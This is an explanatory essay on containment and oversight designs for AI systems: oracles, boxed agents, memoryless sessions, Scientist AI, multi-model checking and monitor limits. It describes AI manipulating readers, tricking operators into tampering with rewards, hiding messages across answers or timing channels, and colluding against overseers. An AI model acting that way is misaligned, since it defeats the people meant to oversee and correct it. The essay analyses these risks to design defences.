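Nobody can know in advance which customers will pay on time, but the company can limit the effect of a bad forecast. The most direct way is to let the model answer questions and do nothing else. Researchers call such a system an oracle. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) starts from a pessimistic case, in which an oracle of unlimited intelligence would earn its highest reward by escaping and at least one possible answer would get people to release it. The paper proposes two designs that should stay safe even in that case.

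### Answers from a short list

A low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of answers that its designers have judged safe. Suppose the finance director asks which of 16 customers is most likely to pay late, and software rejects any answer that isn't one of the 16 names. Since 16 = 2⁴, each answer conveys at most four bits. A thousand such answers convey at most 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes.

This limit holds for every policy in Π. If the list has M answers, the readers have seen one of M^N possible sequences after N questions, so they receive at most log₂(M^N) = N × log₂M bits. If answers are the model's only channel to the outside, two policies that produce the same sequence have the same effects, whatever their goals.

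The same count limits the probability of harm. Let p be the highest probability of harm under any one sequence of answers fixed in advance. Then for every π in Π:

P(harm | π, A, E) ≤ M^N × p

Harm can occur only if at least one possible sequence of answers would lead to it, so the probability of harm is at most the sum of the probabilities that each sequence would. For example, suppose a dishonest employee wants a random six-digit code that the model has seen, and has one attempt to enter it. Without the model's help, his chance of success is one in a million. One answer from the list of 16 can raise that to at most 16 in a million. But five answers have 1,048,576 possible combinations, enough to convey the whole code.

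The bound is therefore strong only for a few answers and a small p. If the company automatically stops supplying whichever customer the oracle names, a single wrong name does damage. A permitted answer can also persuade its reader to do something harmful.

The model must also have no way to convey information except through its answers. If it can choose which of 64 seconds to reply in, the timing can convey up to six more bits, which is more than the answer does. Software can prevent this by releasing every answer at a fixed time. If the model fails to reply or returns something that isn't on the list, the software can substitute a default name from the list.

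Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against combining answers carelessly. Suppose designers are confident that any five-bit message is safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. Each oracle could then supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend checking and rewarding the first half before asking for the second. They also reward a single oracle for one answer at a time, so that spreading a message over several answers doesn't increase its reward. The ten-bit limit holds however the oracles behave, but these precautions work only if the oracles pursue the reward.

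### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Forecasts can change what they predict. If the oracle forecasts that the company will run short of cash at the end of the month, the director may delay some payments and prevent the shortage. Rewarding an oracle for accuracy therefore creates an incentive for self-fulfilling forecasts.

Armstrong's counterfactual oracle removes that reason. Each question goes as follows:

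1. The oracle writes its answer without knowing whether anyone will read it.
2. Software makes a random choice. Usually it ends the episode with a reward of zero and then shows people the answer.
3. Occasionally it hides the answer permanently, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

Let F be the quantity to predict, o the oracle's answer, and I a variable that equals 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. One suitable reward is −I(F − o)². Its expected value, given an erasure, is:

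−Var(F | erasure) − (o − E[F | erasure])²

Nobody reads an erased answer, so o cannot affect F, and the first term is fixed. The oracle maximises its reward by making the second term zero. Its best answer is therefore the expected value of F when nobody reads the forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. A company that would otherwise have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if people saw a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on erased answers but not on published ones. An oracle scored on published answers could have been exactly right about this company by predicting 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That forecast would have raised the company's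 profit by three-quarters.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same argument with a causal diagram. The reward depends only on the world in which nobody reads the answer, so the oracle cannot increase its reward by changing the actual world.

The design suits questions that an automatic system can score. To score an answer about whether a medical treatment works, by contrast, people must test the treatment after an erasure. They must not ask a second oracle the erased question, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. The oracle also learns slowly. With one question a day and a 1 per cent chance of erasure, it receives on average fewer than four scored examples a year. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) avoids real erasures by placing them only in the world model that the oracle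 plans with, but designers must be able to edit that model.

### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, apply a similar idea to BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), an agent that works with a person over many steps. Its computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the reward is zero for every remaining step. The agent chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode only.

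While the door is closed, nothing the agent does can affect the outside world. By the time the operator walks out, all the rewards for the episode are final. An agent that understood this would see no benefit in gaining money or power outside.

However, the agent has to learn how its world works and might learn something false. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that believes its reward is whatever number the computer's memory eventually holds. Such an agent might trick the operator into leaving the room and starting a process that later changes that number. Its belief could fit all its past experience if nobody had ever tampered with the memory.

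To discourage such beliefs, Cohen and colleagues make the agent favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model that uses ℓ units of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is ½, every extra unit halves the weight. A model that tracks how the outside world changes during the episode should need more memory than one that treats the outside world as unchanging until the door opens.

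They call a model benign if the rewards it predicts do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. Their theorem states that, as β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that from some episode onwards the agent always plans with a benign model. The proof combines three facts:

- The agent's chosen model eventually predicts the results of its own actions accurately.
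- Every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one.
- If β is small enough, the agent will probably stop choosing models that need more memory than the true one.

The second fact is an assumption, for which Cohen and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. Among the better-performing agents on a public set of tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. The paper also assumes that nobody tampers with the computer and that the true environment is among the models the agent considers. The agent would have to simulate the entire world to satisfy the last assumption, so no computer could run it.

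The theorem does not give the number of episodes before the agent becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn early that opening the door stops the rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside to make elaborate plans. They describe this argument as informal.

Even a benign agent has a reason to deceive the operator, because it earns its reward by being convincing. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable, since the agent would gain nothing from causing harm outside the room. In a later episode, the operator could ask the agent for the best case against its earlier proposal and so improve their judgement. Cohen and colleagues' argument depends on the agent pursuing the reward. An agent with some other goal could pursue it outside the room through a message the operator carries out.

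### Sessions without memory

BoMAI keeps its history from one episode to the next because it has to learn. A company can instead start every session with the same trained model and delete everything afterwards. If the invoice assistant processes each invoice in a fresh session, it can't use information from one supplier's invoice when it handles another's, whatever policy it follows, and planted text can't stay in its memory for later sessions. It also can't notice that a supplier has billed the same order twice, so the payment system has to check for that.

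The company must also delete saved notes and control less obvious kinds of storage. For example, if the assistant can read its own sent mail, it can leave a message in one session and read it in another.

Deleting memory does not stop sessions from following a common plan, because they all run the same model. Sessions could follow a policy such as "approve every doubtful invoice after 1 March" without communicating, as long as each one knows the date. They could even send a long message in parts, if each session used its invoice number to work out which part to send. So the company still has to add up the bits from all the sessions when it calculates the limit.

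### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio wants to build an AI system that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed this system, called "Scientist AI", and Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues give a formal safety argument for the Predictor, the central component of Scientist AI.

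They blame two parts of ordinary training for hidden goals. A model trained to imitate people may also imitate their drives, such as self-preservation, and a model rewarded for pleasing evaluators may learn to influence them. The Predictor would instead estimate the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed dataset.

Before training, software would label most text as a record of what somebody said. It would record "the merchant wrote that his bank details have changed" as a fact and leave "his bank details have changed" as a hypothesis for the Predictor to assess. This should teach the Predictor to explain what people write instead of copying it.

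A second component, the Explainer, proposes explanations, and the Predictor estimates the probability of each. Suppose the Predictor estimates a 10 per cent chance that the merchant's email is forged, a 90 per cent chance of losing the payment if it is forged, and a 1 per cent chance of losing it if the email is genuine. The overall chance of losing the payment should then be 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 9.9 per cent. If the Predictor directly estimates this chance at 2 per cent, its estimates are inconsistent, and training penalises the inconsistency.

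The main safety requirement is consequence-invariant training, which means that developers must never reward or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause after release. They also must not choose between two saved versions by comparing their accuracy in use, since a version can become accurate by influencing events. They may, however, add later observations to the data for a new training run.

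In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the Predictor's published forecast changes the odds. Under this symmetry, a consequence-invariant Predictor has to treat up and down as mirror images around zero, so it cannot steer the number towards +5 from both sides. It could still steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues require the symmetry only of the training process, because a partly trained Predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors.

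Separate code, which they call the scaffold, decides whether to release each answer. It asks the Predictor how much releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with saying nothing, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. (The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so an increase from 1 to 2 per cent adds about 0.7.)

### The safety theorem and its premises

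A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it with this safeguard would still raise the log-odds of the harm too far over the whole period of use. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. Then at every stage of training:

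P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

The proof is that the dangerous fraction within each band is at most C × R, so the average over all bands is too. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Showing that R and C are small is the difficult part. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, but don't measure either for a real Predictor.

They expect R to be tiny because a serious harmful plan would require many coordinated errors. Suppose a plan works only if 40 particular estimates of harm are all too low. If each estimate were equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the rest, the chance of this would be about one in a trillion. But errors in neural networks are often related. One internal feature that makes the Predictor overlook a certain kind of fraud could lower all 40 estimates. A more detailed version of the bound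 includes terms for such structure, but someone would have to estimate them.

They expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that favours dangerous Predictors. Training could still favour them by accident, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that consequence-invariance is hard to test from a system's behaviour.

The guarantee is also relative to the available data, so even an ideal Predictor will miss a hazard that the data do not reveal. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes, human misuse, prompt injection or agents built around the Predictor.

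### What LawZero has built so far

The 2026 paper describes what the software that labels statements must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. Some of its other premises need testing, such as the assumption that the Predictor will give "X is true" its intended meaning in fields where almost all the data are claims.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests current frontier models for the consistency in the forged-email example, although nobody trained them for it. Earlier work found that language models' probabilities break even simpler rules, such as the rule that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 1. Such tests can show how much the new training would have to improve on current models, but they don't test the Predictor itself.

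In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany. It had already received computing power from NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November that the organisation plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. For now, the case for Scientist AI rests mainly on theory.

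### Limiting policies and limiting incentives

Some of the protection in these designs applies to every policy, and some depends on what training produced:

| Design | What holds for every policy | What depends on the trained system |
|---|---|---|
| Low-bandwidth oracle | Readers receive a limited number of bits | It does not spread a harmful message over many answers |
| Counterfactual oracle | Nobody reads an erased answer | It does not manipulate people through the answers they read |
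| Boxed myopic agent | Nothing leaves the room during an episode | It does not use the operator to cause harm afterwards |
| Sessions without memory | No session inherits another's memory | Sessions do not follow a common plan |
| Scientist AI | The scaffold applies its release rule to every answer | The harm estimates used in that rule are honest |

The middle column also includes ordinary engineering premises, such as working software, a sealed room and no other channels. The right-hand column lists behavioural premises, because an argument from incentives works only if the trained system pursues the reward its designers specified or has no goal.

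BoMAI satisfies that condition by definition, since its algorithm calculates which actions would earn the most reward, but a trained neural network does not look up the reward before it answers. A counterfactual oracle might learn to seek people's trust because in training this led to the same forecasts as seeking accuracy. Removing the reward for published answers would not remove that goal. In the formal claim, an incentive argument shrinks Π to the policies that the reward favours, but it is an open behavioural question whether the trained policy is among them.

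No one can yet settle that question by examining the system for goals, either. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists finding precise, measurable definitions of "goal" and "belief" as a task for mathematicians.

Defenders of these designs can reasonably reply that rewards influence what a system learns, so removing a reward for manipulation should make manipulation less likely. The counterfactual oracle also provides some direct correction. It can't predict which answers software will erase, so a habit of giving manipulative but inaccurate forecasts will lower its score. The habit could survive if it appeared only rarely, or only after training ended.

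Bengio and colleagues' theorem does not depend on why a Predictor is dangerous, so it covers one that has developed a hidden goal of its own, provided C and R are small. They also argue that an agent-like motive should either appear in the Explainer's written reasoning or cause errors that training penalises. They accept that some internal beliefs might never appear in words, and that getting a model to reveal everything it knows remains partly unsolved.

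These replies support using the designs to reduce risk, but they do not provide a bound for every policy. A company that needs such a bound should calculate it from the middle column.

### The pressure to turn tools into agents

A system that only answers questions may also not stay that way. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern argues that systems limited to giving information will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents, which act and learn from the results, and that people who use such systems will therefore lose out to people who use agents.

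The invoice company would probably feel this pressure. Suppose an oracle names the next order to pay and a clerk makes the payment. After she has followed its advice thousands of times, someone will suggest a short program that pays whatever order the oracle names. The oracle still conveys the same number of bits, but each answer now triggers a payment directly. Users will also want the oracle to explain its answers. A 200-word explanation has about 1,200 characters. At eight bits each, it can carry up to 9,600 bits, as much as 2,400 answers from the list of 16.

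A system's answers can also create pressure to make it an agent. *Tools want to become agents* considers a system asked for the best plan that its owner's resources allow. Those resources include the system itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that training for effectiveness tends to make systems behave more like agents, and that laboratories build agents deliberately because customers want them.

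One reply is that prediction from fixed data can still supply most of the intelligence, while only a small part of the system takes actions. Bengio and colleagues have a similar division in mind, with any agency in scaffold code that people can inspect. This division makes the pressure easier to manage, but the safety of the combined system needs a separate argument.

LawZero's first planned product would combine a predictor with agents by estimating the risk of another system's proposed actions and blocking those above a threshold. Bengio told reporters, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, that such a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends supplementing the Predictor with partly independent controls, which seems wise. If the guardrail can only allow or block each action,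 it cannot give an agent more power than the other controls permit, but a dishonest guardrail could let the agent use all the power they permit.

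## Dividing work among models that are not trusted singly

If a guardrail model might be dishonest, a company could add a second model to check it and a third to check them both. Human organisations already work like this, with auditors, rivals and inspectors whom nobody trusts completely. Eric Drexler argues that people can safely use even superhuman AI systems if they divide the work among several of them.

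### Separate systems for separate roles

People discussing advanced AI have often imagined a single agent that makes secret plans and carries them out to pursue its own goals. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed an alternative called comprehensive AI services. Each service performs a limited task, such as translating a text or designing a machine part, with limited time and resources. Together, the services could eventually do everything people want from AI, including developing new services, without any single system that pursues long-term goals.

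Drexler later adapted this idea to large language models and called the result the open agency model, where "agency" means an organisation, like a travel agency. People prompt several models with a goal, the models write competing plans, and people discard most of the plans. The models have to write the plans down because other systems carry them out, and this gives people a chance to read them first.

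In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler describes four roles:

- Models compete to propose plans and criticise them.
- People choose a plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems.
- Specialised agents carry out the plan in small steps, on a budget and a schedule.
- Other systems monitor the work and report to people, who can revise the plan.

Suppose the invoice company expects to run short of cash next month. Three models propose which invoices to pay first. Two others check the proposals for mistakes, such as a missed discount. The finance director picks a plan, the invoice assistant requests the payments, and a monitoring model compares those payments with the plan and reports to the clerk.

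Permissions provide part of the protection. The models that propose plans cannot pay anyone, and the assistant cannot exceed its caps. Even if all the models colluded against the company, the earlier £100,000 limit on losses would still apply, provided the clerk kept checking payments against her own records rather than relying on the monitoring model's report.

Within that limit, the company depends on each model to detect the others' errors, so it needs to know how often they will fail together.

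### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose two models check every transfer request, and either can block it. Each misses one bad request in 10,000. If their failures are independent, the probability that both miss the same bad request is:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

That is once in 100 million. But suppose a tenth of each model's failures have a cause that affects both, such as a style of forgery that neither recognises. This is a common-cause failure, and it raises the joint probability to:

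0.1 × 10⁻⁴ + (0.9 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 10⁻⁵

The pair now fails about once in 100,000 bad requests, so adding the second model has reduced failures by a factor of ten instead of 10,000. A third model with the same weakness would hardly help, because almost all the remaining failures come from the shared cause. To reduce the pair's failure rate to about one in 10 million, the company would have to cut the share of each model's failures due to this cause from a tenth to about a thousandth.

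A deployment that relies on its models failing independently would have to show that they do. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates required of life-critical software, such as that used in aircraft, because measuring such rare failures would take far too much testing.

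Failures can also coincide because some requests are harder than others. Let θ_A(x) be the probability that check A fails on request x, and define θ_B(x) in the same way. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula:

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here p_A and p_B are the models' average failure rates, and the covariance measures how much the two models tend to miss the same requests. Suppose 1 per cent of bad requests are hard. Each model misses one in 100 of the hard ones and none of the others, so its average failure rate is still 10⁻⁴. Even if the models fail independently on each hard request, the rate at which both miss a bad request is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶, which is 100 times the product of the averages.

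A fraudster who worked out which requests were hard would send only those. The pair would then miss one attempt in 10,000, which is no better than a single model does on average. The covariance between the two checks' miss rates can also be negative, if one check is good at the requests that defeat the other. Combining different kinds of check is more likely to achieve this than adding another language model.

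### A second check that may be fault-free

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying two probabilities is legitimate. They were thinking of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults. It was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults at all.

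Let p_A be the probability that the complicated system fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let p_B be the probability that the simple system is imperfect, meaning that it contains a fault that would make it fail on at least one demand. Then:

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

The proof has three steps:

1. A perfect system never fails, so both systems can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
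2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does.
3. B either contains a fault or does not, and this is the same for every demand. If p_A is already known, learning that B has a fault therefore gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand, so the probabilities multiply.

If p_A is one in 1,000 and B has a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect, the bound is one in 100,000. Hard demands don't change the bound, because step 2 already assumes that an imperfect B fails on every demand on which A fails.

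Engineers have to estimate both probabilities, and one mistake could make both estimates too low. For example, the designers of the two systems might have relied on the same wrong safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a term C for common causes, and suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value. The bound in the example then becomes about 2 × 10⁻⁵, and no improvement to either system can reduce it below 10⁻⁵.

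The invoice company could use a language model as A, to review transfers, and the approved account list as B. If the model misses one in 1,000 transfers to unapproved accounts, and the list-checking software has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault, the figures are the same as in the example. However, the model's miss rate is a behavioural premise. Π includes policies that approve everything, for which p_A is 1, so the bound that holds for every policy is 1 per cent plus C. This bound is much weaker for a single transfer, but it covers any number of transfers, because repeated use does not introduce faults into the check.

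A second language model could not replace the account list, because nobody could credibly claim that it might be perfect. With two models, the company must again use the formula with the covariance, so it has to find out how often they fail together.

### Programs written separately

Engineers first faced this problem with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a computer takes the majority answer. The classic test of whether such programs fail independently is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities, working separately, each wrote a Pascal program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. A program failed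 a test if any of its 241 output bits was wrong.

The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the programmers' working environment would do little to reduce the faults that caused these shared failures.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students, keeping the original specification, number of tests and definition of failure. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. In the main trial, at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The researchers traced most of the errors to ambiguous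 or particularly difficult passages in the specification.

Majority voting still helped. A single program failed an average of 387 times in a million tests, while a group of three averaged 131 failures. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. This is a useful improvement for very little money, and Ron and colleagues recommend the method. But if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average group would have failed less than once. A company without a correct reference program also couldn't easily tell whether its group was one of those that never failed.

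Clearer specifications would help, but they would not make failures independent. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming-contest problems with precise specifications. Twelve models wrote solutions in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers calculated how much of the possible benefit from voting the programs achieved:

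(reliability with voting − average reliability alone) / (reliability if failures were independent − average reliability alone)

A value of 1 would mean that voting worked as well as it would if the programs failed independently. The value was 0.43 for groups of three programs and 0.44 for groups of five. Voting in groups of five raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the value fell below 0.3. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt, so a company that gives one model several sets of instructions should not expect much independence.

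### Shared errors in other work

Checking an invoice is more like answering a question than writing a program. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched 33 per cent of the time. In a second set of questions, with 349 models, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

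Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common would probably choose the same one more often than chance predicts. More worryingly, accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this pattern continues, two excellent checkers will make fewer errors than two mediocre ones but will share a larger fraction of them.

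Kim and colleagues also used some models' answers to grade other models. A grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself. It often overrated models from its own company more.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If three forecasts have errors of equal size and correlation ρ, averaging them leaves (1 + 2ρ)/3 of the error variance. Averaging therefore removes only 15 per cent of the variance at a correlation of 0.77, but would remove 53 per cent at 0.2. The company would predict late payments only slightly better by averaging all three models' forecasts than by using one.

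Some of the models in these studies are now old, and nobody seems to have published comparable figures for the newest ones. The studies also measure ordinary mistakes, so they do not show what would happen if the models worked together to try to deceive someone.

### Preventing collusion

Drexler argues that people can readily prevent such collusion. In 2019 he listed five conditions that favour it and five that disrupt it, and in 2025 he added a sixth pair, about communication. Each condition depends partly on the architecture, which engineers control, and partly on how the models behave:

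| Favours collusion | Disrupts collusion | What engineers can arrange | Behavioural premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | The number of systems | They do not all follow one policy |
| Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless everyone joins | A single objection stops the plan | At least one system will object |
| Similar systems | Diverse systems | Different developers, training and tasks | Their goals and weaknesses differ |
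| Free communication | Limited communication | Few permitted channels | They do not hide signals in permitted messages |
| Repeated decisions with visible actions | Single decisions with limited visibility | Fresh sessions and no access to past results | Sessions do not follow a common plan |
| Common knowledge of the situation | No such shared knowledge | The information each system receives | They cannot infer the rest |

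Drexler points out that the arrangements in the third column are often good engineering anyway. A company that wants good plans will ask several different models, and one that wants to find mistakes will use several critics.

The behavioural premises are harder to establish. Suppose ten critics review each plan and any one can stop it. If each critic had an independent 50 per cent chance of joining a collusion, all ten would join about once in 1,000 times. But if there is also a 1 per cent chance that similar training has given all of them the same tendency to collude, the probability that they all collude is at least 1 per cent, however many critics the company adds. This is the same common-cause calculation as before, with a hidden goal as the shared cause.

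In the formal safety claim, Π has to contain every combination of policies that the models might follow, including one in which every critic approves whatever the proposer submits. Adding critics therefore does not lower the bound that holds across all of Π, though it may make harm much less likely in practice. A single critic that objects to everything can also use its veto to stop all the work.

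Drexler considers a pessimistic scenario in which every system is superintelligent and pursues dangerous goals. Each might infer that others like it exist and decide to cooperate with them, even without communicating. He replies that systems this capable would also infer that the company uses different systems as judges and competitors, and would conclude that collusion was too risky.

Drexler's argument is reasonable if at least one judge would expose the others. If all the judges had compatible goals, a sufficiently capable system might infer that, and collusion would not be risky. The argument therefore depends on diversity of goals, which is an open behavioural question. The shared errors of existing models don't settle it, since two models can misread the same invoice without sharing any goal, but they do suggest that having different developers is weak evidence of diversity.

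Using many agents is not enough either, since hundreds of supposedly isolated agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Those agents presumably had similar tasks, so the incident is weaker evidence about Drexler's recommendation to give systems opposing tasks. It does show that engineers should test whether the limits on communication work before relying on them.

### Whether the parts can stay limited

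Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that dividing the work avoids the main difficulty. He expects any system that can do something important to have at least one part capable enough to be dangerous. He thinks making that part safe would involve the whole alignment problem, the problem of making an advanced AI pursue the goals people intend.

Drexler replies that he never assumed the parts would be weak. The open agency model describes roles, and he writes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". One superintelligent model could write plans while others criticised them. This answers the first half of Soares's objection. The second half depends on whether the critics would expose a dishonest planner, which in turn depends on the behavioural premises about collusion.

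Supporters of formal verification would instead let one component be as capable as necessary, but accept only those of its designs that pass a check against a formal specification. This does not require honest critics, but it works only where people can write an adequate specification and world model. Supporters want a system that can safely do certain important tasks soon, and they accept that this leaves for later the hardest problem, which is how to build a system that humanity could rely on permanently.

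Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, raises a related objection in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He argues that less powerful services are easier to make safe but harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. While writing the essay, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise that impression as he wrote. He does not see how separate services for understanding, writing and safety research could have divided that work. He also notes that networks trained on a whole task already tend to outperform systems that people have divided into parts.

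Someone or something must also combine the services. Ngo suspects that this would require an overseer that understands the world broadly and can pursue long-term plans. If the overseer had goals of its own, it could use the other services to achieve them. He expects Drexler to answer that the overseer could consist of limited services too. They would then disagree about whether such an arrangement could compete.

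Events since 2019 partly support both sides. Language models have shown that one system can have very broad abilities, and Drexler acknowledges that this weakens his argument that general agents would be needlessly complicated to build. But a company can also give the same general model a narrow role with a prompt and a short list of permissions, as the invoice company does. This makes it easy to divide the work, but also tempting to fill every role with copies of one model, which gives up most of the diversity that Drexler's argument depends on.

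Ngo and Drexler agree about one danger. If a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI system's strategic advice, or on how another system carries it out, competition will push the company to remove her from the process. The company might then give the combined system an unlimited goal, such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler considers this danger more relevant than other threats.

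The invoice company could make this harder by having the payment system reject any plan that the finance director has not approved with her own login. But if she always approves what the critics recommend, she is no longer an independent check. She could reduce this risk by sometimes working out a payment plan herself before reading the models' proposals, and by asking the clerk to insert mistakes into some plans to see whether the critics find them.

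## Harm that passes through permitted outputs

A finance director who approves payment plans has to read what the models write about them, and that text can itself do harm. Suppose the invoice assistant also sends her a monthly report on suppliers. One report advises her to drop the paper merchant because he delivered late four times in the spring. He did, but the report omits that the company placed those four orders late. She drops him and signs a more expensive contract with another supplier. The assistant has sent a permitted message to a permitted reader, and every payment still goes to an approved account.

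The payment system can check a transfer's recipient by comparing two numbers. The rule that a report must not mislead has no similar check, because software would have to know what happened, what the director already believed, and which missing facts would have changed her mind. Moon and Varshney's proof about an agent's actions could guarantee who receives the report, but it could not guarantee that the report is fair.

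Other harms get past action boundaries in the same way. An analysis of early-payment discounts might use only correct figures, but take them from the three months in which discounts happened to save money. A message might press the director to decide before she has time to check it. Accurate information can also be dangerous. The same answer about a chemical can help one reader store it safely and help another hurt people, so software that checks only the text cannot distinguish the two cases.

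### Rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and stops the program before a forbidden one. Reference monitors and firewalls work this way. Call one complete sequence of steps a run. The rule then has to meet three conditions:

- Each run, taken alone, either obeys the rule or breaks it, because the monitor sees only the run in front of it.
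- Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can repair it, because the monitor cannot see the future and the program might stop at any moment.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such rules "safety properties", a technical term for requirements that some definite bad thing never happens. The account list enforces the rule that no transfer goes to an unapproved account. Any such transfer breaks the rule as soon as it goes out, whatever the assistant does before or afterwards.

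The rule that every supplier must eventually receive payment fails the third condition, because a payment that hasn't arrived yet might still come. Adding a 30-day deadline turns the rule into a safety property, because a violation can be detected on day 31. But stopping the assistant on day 31 would not pay the supplier, and Schneider notes that some safety properties can't be enforced by a monitor that works by stopping the system.

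Many rules about information fail the first condition. Whether a message reveals a secret depends on whether the program would have sent the same message if the secret had been different, and the monitor never observes that other run. A ban on favouritism has the same problem. A recommendation to pay the merchant last is favouritism only if the assistant would have treated an identical invoice from someone else differently.

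Designers can often enforce a stricter rule that implies the one they want. In Schneider's example, a monitor stops a program from sending any message after it has read a file. This keeps the file's contents from leaking through messages, but it also blocks every harmless message the program would send after the read. Data labels like those in FIDES also block some harmless actions to prevent leaks, but they draw finer distinctions. At the extreme, a rule that permits no runs would prevent every leak.

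The ban on misleading reports fails for a different reason. A violation would occur at a definite point in the run, when the director receives the report. But the monitor also needs a test that a computer can carry out on each step, and nobody has one for "misleading". The company could require each report to cite at least three delivery records, which software can check, but the report about the merchant cited four and would have passed.

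Schneider's limits apply to monitors that can only stop a program or replace a step. Monitors that can also insert actions, or suppress actions while letting the program continue, can enforce somewhat more. Tools that analyse a whole program before it runs can also enforce more, but nobody can yet analyse a language model well enough to show that its reports will be fair.

### Information inside permitted messages

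A permitted message can also carry information that its reader should not receive. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to keep the data from the program's owner. The customer can block files and messages, but the owner has to receive a bill, and the program could encode information in the amount. The program could also signal by changing how fast the computer runs, which another program can observe.

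Lampson sorted these routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. He thought a supervisor program would have to block them all, and doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

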